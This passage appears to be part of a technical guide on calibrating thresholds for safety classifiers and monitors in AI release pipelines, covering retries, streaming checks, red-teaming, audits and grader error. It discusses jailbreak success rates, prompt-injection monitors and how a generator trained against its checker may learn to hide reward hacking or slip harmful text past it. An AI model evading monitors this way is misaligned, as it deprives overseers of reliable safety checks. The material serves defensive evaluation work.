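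Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation in this system to passing a request up to a manager. Anthropic ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. If the probe had refused exchanges at the same threshold instead of escalating them, it would have refused 5.5% of traffic.

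| System | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and well supported, although part of it came from newer models and better software rather than from the cascade. The evidence on security is thinner because the four rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per 1,000 queries, a range that includes every other rate in the table. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system in about 1,700 hours, but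 outside experts found one for the cascade of two text classifiers.

Anthropic says the new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The cascade of text classifiers also refused much less production traffic than its 0.1% setting on WildChat would suggest, so refusal rates on WildChat and on production traffic are not interchangeable.

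### Why the probe helped more than another text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of checkers on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than combining it with a smaller text classifier. The Haiku-based classifier's scores were also less correlated with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. All three were trained on similar examples, but the probe uses the guarded model's internal state while the classifiers use only the text, so the probe plausibly detects different signs of harm.

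Lower correlation may not be the whole explanation. On its own, the probe also stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and nearly as many as the Haiku-based one, so it would probably have been the better addition even with the same correlation. A text classifier as accurate as the probe would have made a cleaner comparison. The researchers also chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which inflates every pair's measured success. However, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so that pair's result doesn't depend on precise tuning.

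The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, which is a good reason to let it escalate exchanges but not refuse them on its own.

### Thresholds in order of priority

Different scores may call for different responses. Joshi and colleagues designed MultiRisk for pipelines that check scores in a fixed order and let the first score above its threshold determine what happens to the output. In their simplest example, which has two scores, the system first checks the unsafety score s₁. If s₁ is above t₁, the system declines to answer, at a cost of C₁. Otherwise, it checks s₂, which measures how repetitive the output is. If s₂ is above t₂, the system generates a new output, at a cost of C₂. If neither score is above its threshold, the system releases the output unmodified, at a cost of 1.

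The operator sets a budget for each intervention, β₁ and β₂, and chooses the thresholds that minimise

P(s₁ ≤ t₁ and s₂ ≤ t₂),

subject to

C₁ × P(s₁ > t₁) ≤ β₁ and C₂ × P(s₁ ≤ t₁ and s₂ > t₂) ≤ β₂.

The objective is to minimize the loss from drafts released unmodified, while the constraints limit the losses from refusing and regenerating. Lowering either threshold reduces unmodified releases but brings the corresponding loss closer to its limit, β₁ or β₂. The solution is therefore to set t₁ as low as β₁ allows, then t₂ as low as β₂ allows for the remaining drafts.

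In the invented service, suppose C₁ is 1 and β₁ is 0.05, so the service can refuse at most 5% of drafts. Setting t₁ to 1 would refuse 10.9%, so it has to use 2, which refuses only 2.9%. If C₂ is 0.2 and β₂ is 0.02, it can regenerate up to 10% of all drafts, or 10,000. It then picks the lowest t₂ for which at most 10,000 of the remaining 97,070 drafts score higher.

Like conformal risk control, MultiRisk treats the next draft as a worst case. A higher t₁ sends more drafts to the second check, so MultiRisk also has to allow for error in t₁, which it does by calculating t₂ as if t₁ were slightly higher than the value the pipeline uses. The budgets then hold on average over calibration sets. Adding a lower-priority score never changes the thresholds already set.

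Joshi and colleagues tested the method on answers by a small open-weight model, Alpaca-7B, to questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing. They used three scores in order:

1. Llama Guard 3's average probability for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm.
2. Its average probability for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations.
3. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the generator was about its own words.

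A score above its threshold led to a stock refusal. Over ten random splits and a wide range of budgets, the cost of each intervention stayed close to its budget. MultiRisk also achieved a lower objective than Learn then Test, partly because Learn then Test provides a stronger guarantee and corrects for testing many combinations of thresholds. With 500 examples, a version of MultiRisk without the safety margins performed almost identically.

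In the experiment, the costs in both the budgets and the objective came from a model that rates helpfulness, so the budgets limited the loss of helpfulness from refusals. The experiment does not show how many harmful answers got through. An operator who needs to cap the miss rate would have to add that cap to the constraints, using labelled harmful drafts.

### One threshold or one for each category

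A checker that scores several categories of harm can combine the scores into one. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a guard model that uses the highest of its 14 category scores when researchers compare it with other guards. It has separate thresholds for requests and responses, which flag at most 5% of safe items. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also uses separate thresholds for what users ask and what the model provides. Other guards start from a single score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) applies an adjustable threshold to the probability that a text is unsafe, and criticises Qwen3Guard for not allowing adjustments by category.

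Separate thresholds are better when some harms are much worse than others. Suppose the invented checker's score is the highest of its category scores, and two of the 40 harmful drafts at level 2 contain weapons instructions. Releasing either of those is a loss of 1,000, and releasing any other harmful draft is a loss of 100. Lowering the pooled threshold from 2 to 1 would avoid a loss of 2 × 1,000 + 38 × 100 = 5,800 but add a loss of 7,920 from refusals, so the operator would leave it at 2 and release the weapons instructions. If only 200 of the harmless drafts at level 2 have a weapons score of 2, a separate weapons threshold of 1 would avoid a loss of 2,000 while refusing only those 200 harmless drafts.

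Separate cut-offs for each category help when a judge scores some categories more harshly than others. A single cut-off may be enough if the operator calibrates each category separately and the harms are equally serious.

Averaging across categories is riskier than taking the maximum. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, an answer with a 90% probability of containing weapons instructions and almost none of violent crime or self-harm would score only 30%. Voting across categories is even riskier. Pollanen warns that an m-of-n rule is for tests of the same requirement, and that each mandatory requirement needs its own check. If one checker looked for weapons instructions, another for insults and a third for privacy violations, a two-of-three rule would release weapons instructions that contained no insults or privacy violations.

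Separate thresholds require more labelling and produce more false alarms. If fourteen categories each flagged 5% of safe items independently, together they would flag 51% of them. Keeping the total below 5% however the flags overlap would require a limit of about 0.36% for each category. A practical compromise is to give the few most serious categories their own thresholds and pool the rest.

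## Repeated drafts and repeated checks

The error rates in the invented example describe one draft that the checker scores once. Many pipelines repeat the drafting or the checking. A user who gets a refusal can send the request again, the pipeline may generate a new draft, and a service that shows text as it is generated may check one response dozens of times. Each repetition is another chance to release something harmful or stop something harmless, so a threshold that keeps an error rate under its cap for one draft and one check can fail to do so for a whole request.

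### How retries add up

Suppose that every draft for a harmful request is harmful, and that the checker misses each one independently with probability m. The chance that at least one of n drafts gets through is

P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

At t=2, where m is 5%, ten attempts have a 40% chance of releasing at least one harmful draft. At t=1, the chance is still 9.6%. To keep it at 5%, the hypothetical checker would need a miss rate of about 0.5% per draft, which it reaches only by withholding everything. The operator could instead limit how often a user can try again.

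Automatic redrafting helps harmless requests. If the pipeline asks for a second draft after each flag, the user gets a refusal only when the checker flags both. If the drafts are independent, this has the same effect on error rates as requiring two checkers to object. At t=2, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the miss rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. With a released harm counted as 100 and a wrongful refusal as 1, the invented service's daily loss rises from 6,980 to about 9,790. At t=1, one redraft gives a miss rate of about 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which reduces the daily loss to 2,980 but requires 10,890 extra drafts a day. An operator who adds redrafting should therefore consider a stricter threshold too.

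### Redrafting until the checker accepts

These figures assume the worst case, since generators decline many harmful requests. Let h be the probability that a draft for a given request is harmful, and f the false-alarm rate. The checker then accepts a draft with probability

a = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − f).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how often such a loop ends in a correct answer. With harm in place of correctness, it becomes

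P(harmful release within n drafts) = (h × m / a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ).

As n grows, this approaches h × m / a, the share of accepted drafts that are harmful. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same limit and shows that the loop needs 1/a drafts on average. The table uses the invented checker's error rates at t=2.

| Share of drafts that are harmful, h | One draft | Up to two drafts | Redraft until accepted |
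|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 31% |
| 100% | 5% | 9.8% | 100% |

Redrafting adds little risk when the generator usually writes something safe, but a lot when it nearly always complies with harmful requests. A pipeline that stops after two flagged drafts avoids most of the added risk in the bottom rows of the table.

For ordinary harmful requests, h is often tiny but above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, picking the most likely token at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and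 27%. An automatic judge graded the responses, and some of those it marked harmful may be false alarms. Even if all 10,000 responses to every request were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for about 63% of requests.

### When attempts resemble each other

The retry arithmetic assumes independence, meaning that the checker's result on one draft says nothing about its result on the next. Drafts for the same request share a subject and often their phrasing, so a checker that catches one will probably catch another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models this by giving each problem its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Applied to misses, the chance that the checker catches all n harmful drafts is

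P(no release) = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, α = m × (1 − ρ)/ρ, β = (1 − m) × (1 − ρ)/ρ, and ρ is the correlation between misses on two drafts for the same request. With an average miss rate of 5%, the chance of at least one release is as follows.

| Attempts | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 14% |
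| 100 | 99% | 69% | 23% |

Correlation also reduces the benefit of redrafting. If ρ is 0.5 for false alarms, a second draft cuts the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1.0%, rather than to the 0.04% it would reach if false alarms were independent.

Measured success rates also level off with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% in ten and 99% in 100. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model solved the average maths problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving one at least once in ten tries. The measured rates for each problem give an average of 61%, because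 the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

*UpSkill* (2026) discounts repeated attempts with the same formula that gives a panel's effective number of judges, and calls the formula crude. At ρ = 0.5, the formula treats ten attempts as 1.8 independent ones and gives a 9% chance of release. The beta model gives 14%, so the formula is a poor basis for a retry limit.

Assuming that attempts are independent is more cautious when they vary only by chance, but not when an attacker adapts to each refusal. Where possible, the operator should run the full retry policy on labelled harmful requests and count how many end in a release. Any confidence bound should then use the request, rather than the draft, as its unit.

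Repeated checks of one draft also tend to share mistakes, as panels of judges do. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Given enough candidates, a majority vote over several checks makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This happened on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

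### Checking text as it is written

A service that streams its answers cannot wait for the complete text, so it checks the partial response after every sentence or even every token. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, 50 checks wrongly stop 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% of harmless outputs. Successive checks cover mostly the same text, so the true figure could be lower, but it cannot exceed 50 × 0.1% = 5%.

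Unfinished text can also cause errors in a checker that works well on complete responses. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guards on StreamSafe, a benchmark whose responses include the model's reasoning. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 91.8% on complete responses, but wrongly stopped 59.4% of the safe ones when it checked them sentence by sentence. Qwen3Guard scored 95.3% and wrongly stopped 45.4%.

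Yu and colleagues trained their own guard, SentGuard, on partial as well as complete responses. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones. They did not set the guards to the same false-alarm rate, so the comparison reflects both the quality of each guard and the strictness of its threshold.

SentGuard holds each sentence until it passes the check, while the generator writes the next one. In a simulation with an average of 16 checks per response, this added 36 milliseconds at ordinary writing speeds. Pausing the generator for every check added 576 milliseconds.

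### Setting t on the worst score

A pipeline stops an output if any of its scores is above t, which is the same as saying that its highest score is above t. The operator can therefore treat the highest score as the score of the whole output. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, give a procedure that amounts to the following steps, here with higher scores meaning more risk:

1. Collect n harmless outputs and score each one at every point where the live service would check it.
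2. Keep only the highest score from each output.
3. Choose the lowest t for which the number of outputs with a highest score above t, k, satisfies P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the service will then wrongly stop at most a fraction α of harmless outputs, regardless of how many checks each output gets or how the checks are correlated. For α = 2% and δ = 5%, the method needs a sample of at least 149 harmless outputs. In a sample of 1,000, at most 12 may have a highest score above t.

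Suppose the invented service starts streaming its answers. Of 1,000 harmless outputs, 60 reach level 3 or higher at some check, and 10 reach level 4 or higher. At t=2 the pipeline would stop 6% of this sample, three times the rate for a single check of the finished text. At t=3 it would stop 10 outputs, which is within the limit of 12. The operator would also need to measure the miss rate again, because repeated checks give harmful outputs more chances to reach a high score too. An operator who wants a guarantee only on average can apply conformal risk control to the same scores, the highest for each output.

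Some systems raise an alarm only after two high scores in a row. For these systems, the operator should take the lower score in each neighbouring pair and keep the highest of those. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares such a system, Qwen3Guard-Stream, with its own checker, ToRA, which acts on a single high score. With false alarms limited to 5%, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7% of unsafe responses with a median delay of 7 tokens, and ToRA caught 83.6% with a median delay of 5. At a limit of 1%, the delays grew to 17 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3 for ToRA, so a stricter limit on false alarms can let more harmful text through before the alarm.

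An ordinary miss rate hides this delay because it counts an alarm on the last word as a catch. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms for a different failure, in which a model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule that checked only whether a response had hit that limit had an almost perfect AUROC, though it could never give a warning. One detector flagged more than three times as much of the text just before the loop as other detectors with nearly equal AUROC did. For harmful text that users see immediately, annotators can mark where the harm begins, and the operator can then set t on the highest score before that point. A service that holds back each sentence until it has been checked can also count the score of the first harmful sentence.

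### One threshold or a sequential test

A single threshold ignores the pattern of earlier scores. A sequential test uses it by calculating, after each step k,

M_k = p(scores so far | failure) / p(scores so far | success),

and raising an alarm when this ratio gets high enough. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier for each step and set the alarm level with the same worst-score procedure. They tested it on AI agents and reasoning models, where failure means a wrong final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with false alarms limited to 40%, the test caught 78% of failures. A single threshold on the raw scores, with the same guarantee, caught 36%.

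Schirmer and colleagues judged the single threshold more favorably in July 2026. Their monitor scores an output at each step and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which they set by risk control. They compared it with two versions of the sequential test on solutions to maths problems, single harmful responses, and conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave.

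The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit throughout. The sequential test that sets its alarm level by theory exceeded the limit at 5% and 10% on one model's maths solutions, probably because it had to estimate the ratio. The single threshold had the highest power, the share of failures that a monitor catches, on single harmful responses, and the calibrated sequential test had the highest power on the red-team conversations.

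The single threshold also raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution on the maths problems. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches failures that emerge late will look slower by this measure, so part of the single threshold's advantage may come from differences in which failures each monitor caught.

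The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. On the red-team conversations, where Llama Guard scored the exchange after each turn, power stayed below 0.8, so the monitors missed more than a fifth of harmful conversations. On the single responses, a small model trained to detect harm token by token brought power close to 1. On the maths problems, with a false alarm rate near 30%, power fell from over 0.9 with a dedicated checker to about 0.5 with the generator's own confidence, which takes no extra computation.

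The two papers used different tasks and checkers, so neither result shows which method is better. A single threshold is easier to start with because it doesn't need a classifier for each step. It also lets the operator cap missed failures directly, using the highest risk scores of harmful outputs. A sequential test is worth trying if scores tend to drift as an output gets longer.

### Rewriting one claim at a time

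A streaming pipeline can repeat both drafting and checking while it generates a response. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system that pauses when the generator is likely to end a sentence or line, and treats the text since the last pause as one claim. A guard model then scores the response so far. If the score for "safe" does not exceed the score for every unsafe category by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and the generator writes it again. When the generator gets stuck, the system adds random changes to its stored internal state to produce different wording.

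This took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with stored calculations, compared with over 40 for writing ten full responses and keeping the safest. Kang and colleagues state that, without the random changes, the method produces the same mix of responses as redrafting the whole text until the guard accepts it, but a simple example suggests otherwise. Suppose half of all responses open with a risky claim, after which only 10% of continuations pass, and the other half open with a claim after which all continuations pass. Redrafting whole responses leaves the risky opening in one of every 11 accepted responses, while rewriting only the second claim leaves it in half. Rewriting claim by claim can therefore keep a risky opening that a fresh draft would probably avoid.

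C-SafeGen also produces a certificate, an upper limit on risk that holds with a stated confidence for prompts like those used for calibration. It defines the risk of a response as

risk = 1 − the guard's probability for "safe".

The proof limits only the average of this number, not the share of responses that a person would call harmful or the risk of any single response. If every response were harmful but the guard gave each one a 3% chance of being unsafe, the average would be 3%, and the system could certify a risk below 10%.

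In the experiments, measured risk stayed below the certified limit of 10% in every configuration, but the measurement also used a guard's score. One of the guards was a ShieldGemma model, from the family that missed half of the harmful items in Hu's benchmark. Rewriting makes guard errors more important, because the system keeps trying until the guard accepts a claim, and the guard will accept some claims by mistake. To certify harm as people judge it, an operator would have to label a sample of final responses and calculate the bound from those labels.

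### Training the generator against its checker

Training can build the search for acceptable drafts into the generator itself. The obvious approach is to penalise drafts in proportion to the checker's probability of harm, q, which is the kind of training that Ball and Haupt say pushes drafts towards the threshold. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards drafts that the filter can classify confidently. The simplest version of the reward is

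−q if q is below 0.5, and −(1 − q) otherwise.

The score is lowest when the risk score, q, is 0.5 and highest when q is 0 or 1. The main version adds a helpfulness score, u, giving u − q when q is below 0.5 and u + q otherwise. As printed, this formula gives a certainly unsafe draft one point more than an equally helpful draft that is certainly safe. An operator who copies the method should use u + q − 1 when q is 0.5 or higher.

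Ball and Haupt trained four generators with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then graded the filtered responses to 1,000 new prompts for harm (0 to 3) and helpfulness (1 to 4).

| Generator | Harm: untrained | Harm: main reward | Harm: filter only | Helpfulness: untrained | Helpfulness: main reward | Helpfulness: filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 |
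| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

Harm fell for every generator, and helpfulness rose or showed no significant change under the main reward. When the filter's score was the only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its refusals passed the filter but made it nearly useless. This was the study's clearest case of a generator exploiting its reward.

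A third reward encouraged openly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. It made three of the four systems more harmful and all four less helpful. The filter blocked 305 responses from the largest model, up from 33, but some harmful answers still got through.

The separate grader is a strength because it shows that the gains were not confined to the filter's own scores. But the study compares the trained generators with untrained ones, not with generators trained on the simple penalty. It shows that training with a filter can help, but not that avoiding the threshold is the reason. Ball and Haupt also acknowledge that the method depends on the filter being more accurate far from its threshold, which may not hold well enough for very serious harms.

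More broadly, a generator may learn to write harmful text that its checker accepts. Ball and Haupt cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on monitoring a model's written reasoning for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). Too much training pressure from the monitor could lead the model to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping it.

The operator cannot detect this from the checker's own figures. Suppose the invented service trains its generator against the checker, and the number of harmful drafts withheld at t=2 falls from 950 a day to 100. If the checker still misses 5% of harmful drafts, the generator now writes about 105 a day and the service releases five. If the generator still writes 1,000 a day but has learned to write them in ways the checker usually misses, the service releases 900. The checker withholds 100 a day in both cases, so the operator needs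 people, or a checker that played no part in the training, to label a sample of the released drafts.

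## Testing and justifying a threshold before and after launch

After choosing a threshold, an operator still needs evidence that it works and a record of why the remaining errors are acceptable. Before launch, the operator can test the threshold on labelled drafts, try it on live traffic and hire experts to attack it. After launch, people can audit a sample of released or withheld drafts. None of these methods alone measures well both how often the pipeline releases bad drafts and how often it withholds good ones.

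| Evidence | What it shows about misses | What it shows about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test at a fixed threshold | The miss rate, for the kinds of harm in the test set | The false-alarm rate, if the harmless drafts resemble the service's own |
| Live trial in which the checker takes no action | Nothing, unless people label drafts it did not flag | A close upper limit when harm is rare |
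| Expert red-teaming | Kinds of draft that get through, and the effort needed to find them | Nothing |
| Audit of released drafts | The number of misses | Nothing |
| Audit of withheld drafts | The number of harmful drafts caught, which the miss rate also requires | The number of false alarms |

### Testing a frozen threshold

A held-out test uses labelled drafts that played no part in choosing t. Before running it, the operator settles everything that affects a decision, including the judge's version, the rubric, the rule for malformed replies and the limit on redrafts. If the operator changes t because the result is disappointing, the test drafts become calibration data, and the operator needs new labelled drafts to test the new threshold.

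In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict events such as an agent obeying a hidden instruction. For each of four datasets, Gao fixed the data splits and the monitor's design, then set thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate under 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Gao also decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of cases. On AgentDojo, Gao ran the test once and kept failed runs in the record. The table shows monitors that combine activations with the visible text.

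| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | False alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

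No monitor met the 80% target, although some had high AUROCs. A secondary AgentDojo monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once in ten attempts.

The main AgentDojo monitors also exceeded their 10% limit on false alarms, with rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had a 0.2% chance of occurring. Freezing the threshold made this failure visible.

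Certifying a false-alarm rate of even 10% takes 29 independent harmless cases, and ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 for calibration. No threshold qualified, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports the lack of a qualifying threshold rather than claiming a false-alarm rate of zero. In a release pipeline, a checker that never raises an alarm releases everything, so the operator should decide beforehand what happens if no threshold qualifies.

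The results don't show that such monitors generally fail. The AgentDojo test covered one attack and one small model, and it had 38 positive cases, though Gao had required 40. Gao had also seen earlier results on the first two datasets.

An overall detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of case. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, every attack that the main monitors caught was in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The text-only monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A release test needs results broken down by type of harm, since a pipeline can meet an overall cap while releasing every harmful draft of a rare type.

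### Trials without enforcement

In a trial without enforcement, the checker scores live traffic but withholds nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that reports what the filter finds without acting on it. A single trial can show how much traffic each threshold would flag. For the invented service, this is 10.9% at t=1, 2.9% at t=2, 1.3% at t=3 and 0.6% at t=4.

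These figures include harmful drafts as well as false alarms. At t=2, 950 of the 2,930 flagged drafts are harmful, so the operator needs people to label a sample of flagged drafts to estimate the false-alarm rate. When harm is very rare, the share flagged is a useful upper limit on that rate. Anthropic's month-long trial flagged 0.05% of traffic, so its false-alarm rate could hardly have been higher than that. The share flagged doesn't measure misses, since a checker that flagged nothing would score 0% and miss everything harmful.

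During a trial, users see drafts that the new checker would have withheld, so any existing safeguards should stay on. Because users don't see the new checker's refusals, they have no reason to rephrase a request or try again. The trial therefore cannot measure how retries would change either error rate.

### What red-teaming measures

Red-teaming shows how hard it is to get harmful material past the system. When testing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious vulnerability if a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants found one such vulnerability in the production system in about 198,000 attempts.

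That result does not mean that the system misses one harmful draft in 198,000, because the attempts include failed experiments and requests that the generator may have declined by itself. The numerator counts successful strategies, not released drafts, and an attacker can use a successful strategy repeatedly. Everyday harmful requests also differ from these attacks. Most users don't spend 30 hours looking for a way through, as the successful participant did, but they may ask about kinds of harm that the red team never tried.

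Replaying stored attacks comes closer to measuring a miss rate, but only for those attacks. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 stored red-team exchanges succeed. An operator can add successful attacks to the test set as a separate group, so they don't distort the estimate for ordinary traffic.

Red-teaming can also measure how useful the released material is, which a miss rate doesn't capture. Some attacks hide a request in fragments and make the model disguise its answer. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the checker this way may receive a worse answer, though other disguises could reduce accuracy less.

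### Auditing released drafts

At t=2, the invented service releases 97,070 drafts a day, of which 50 are harmful. Reviewers who read 1,000 released drafts at random would find 0.5 harmful ones on average, and 60% of the time they would find none. If they drew all 1,000 from level 2, they would find five on average and almost always at least one.

An audit of level 2 alone is a good way to collect examples of misses, but it cannot estimate the total. Level 1 holds 92% of released drafts and ten of the 50 harmful ones. An operator who samples both levels can estimate the total by weighting each by its size:

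harmful drafts released = Σ N_k × (x_k / n_k),

where N_k is the number of drafts released at level k, n_k is the number audited and x_k is the number found to be harmful. Suppose people audit 1,000 drafts from each level and find none harmful at level 1 and five at level 2. The estimate is

89,110 × 0/1,000 + 7,960 × 5/1,000 ≈ 40.

Without the weights, five harmful drafts in 2,000 would give an estimated total of 243, because level 2 makes up half the sample but only 8% of released drafts.

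Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from level 1. Finding one harmful draft there would raise the estimate from 40 to 129, and finding none still leaves a 95% upper limit of about 267 harmful drafts at that level. With 2,000 labels, the estimate of the total is most precise when about 63% of the sample comes from level 1, even though most audits there find nothing. An even split is almost as precise, with a standard error of about 34 harmful drafts, compared with 49 for a random sample of the same size.

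To calculate the miss rate from this total, the operator also needs the number of harmful drafts the pipeline withheld. With 950 withheld and an estimated 40 released, the miss rate is 4%. If level 1 contained 267 harmful drafts, the miss rate would be about 24%. Combining audits from several weeks narrows the range, as long as the traffic, generator and checker stay the same.

### Errors in the labels

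A language model can grade far more drafts than people can, but its mistakes distort the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect. For harmful drafts, it becomes

graded share = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀),

where θ is the true harmful share, q₁ is the share of harmful drafts that the grader marks as harmful, and q₀ is the share of harmless drafts that it marks as harmless.

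Suppose a grader with q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 99% reads all 97,070 released drafts. It marks 45 of the 50 harmful drafts as harmful, along with 970 harmless ones. The raw count is 1,015, about 20 times the true number. The Rogan–Gladen correction rearranges the formula:

θ = (graded share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J for the grader. When J is small, any error in the other figures has a large effect on the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₀ and q₁ from items that people have also labelled, and calculates confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in both samples.

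With exact error rates, the correction gives the true count of 50 harmful drafts. But if the grader's true q₀ were 98.9% and the operator used 99%, the corrected count would be 159. If the true q₀ were 99.1%, the corrected count would be negative. For rare harms, few operators could measure q₀ precisely enough to use this correction.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating q₀ and q₁. The operator grades everything with the model, has people label a random subsample, and subtracts the model's average error there:

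θ = graded share − average of (model's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size.

The correction works well for the drafts that the invented service withholds, about a third of which are harmful. Suppose the same grader marks 29.9% of the 2,930 withheld drafts as harmful. In a random subsample of 300, it marks 90 as harmful and people mark 97. The corrected share is 29.9% + 7/300 = 32.2%, close to the true 32.4%. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 when using the 300 human labels alone.

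For released drafts, the same method does worse than ignoring the grader. With 1,000 human labels, its standard error is about 308 harmful drafts, compared with 70 for the human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms far outnumber the real harms. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the grader, which would be close to zero here.

The grader is more useful for choosing which released drafts reviewers should read. If reviewers label 500 of the 1,015 drafts the grader marked as harmful and 500 of the rest, then weight the two groups by size, the standard error falls from 70 to about 32.

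These calculations assume that the grader catches 90% of the harmful drafts that the checker missed. A grader that is also a language model may tend to miss the same drafts as the checker. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the grader would catch only about 12 of the 50 released harmful drafts, even though it caught 90% of harmful drafts overall. The operator should therefore measure q₁ on drafts that the checker missed, and the human sample should include some drafts that neither model flagged.

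A grader's error rates can also differ between generators. Fiedler had two graders mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both generators gave a confident but wrong result that the more accurate one was worse. An operator comparing harm before and after a generator update therefore needs human labels on drafts from both versions.

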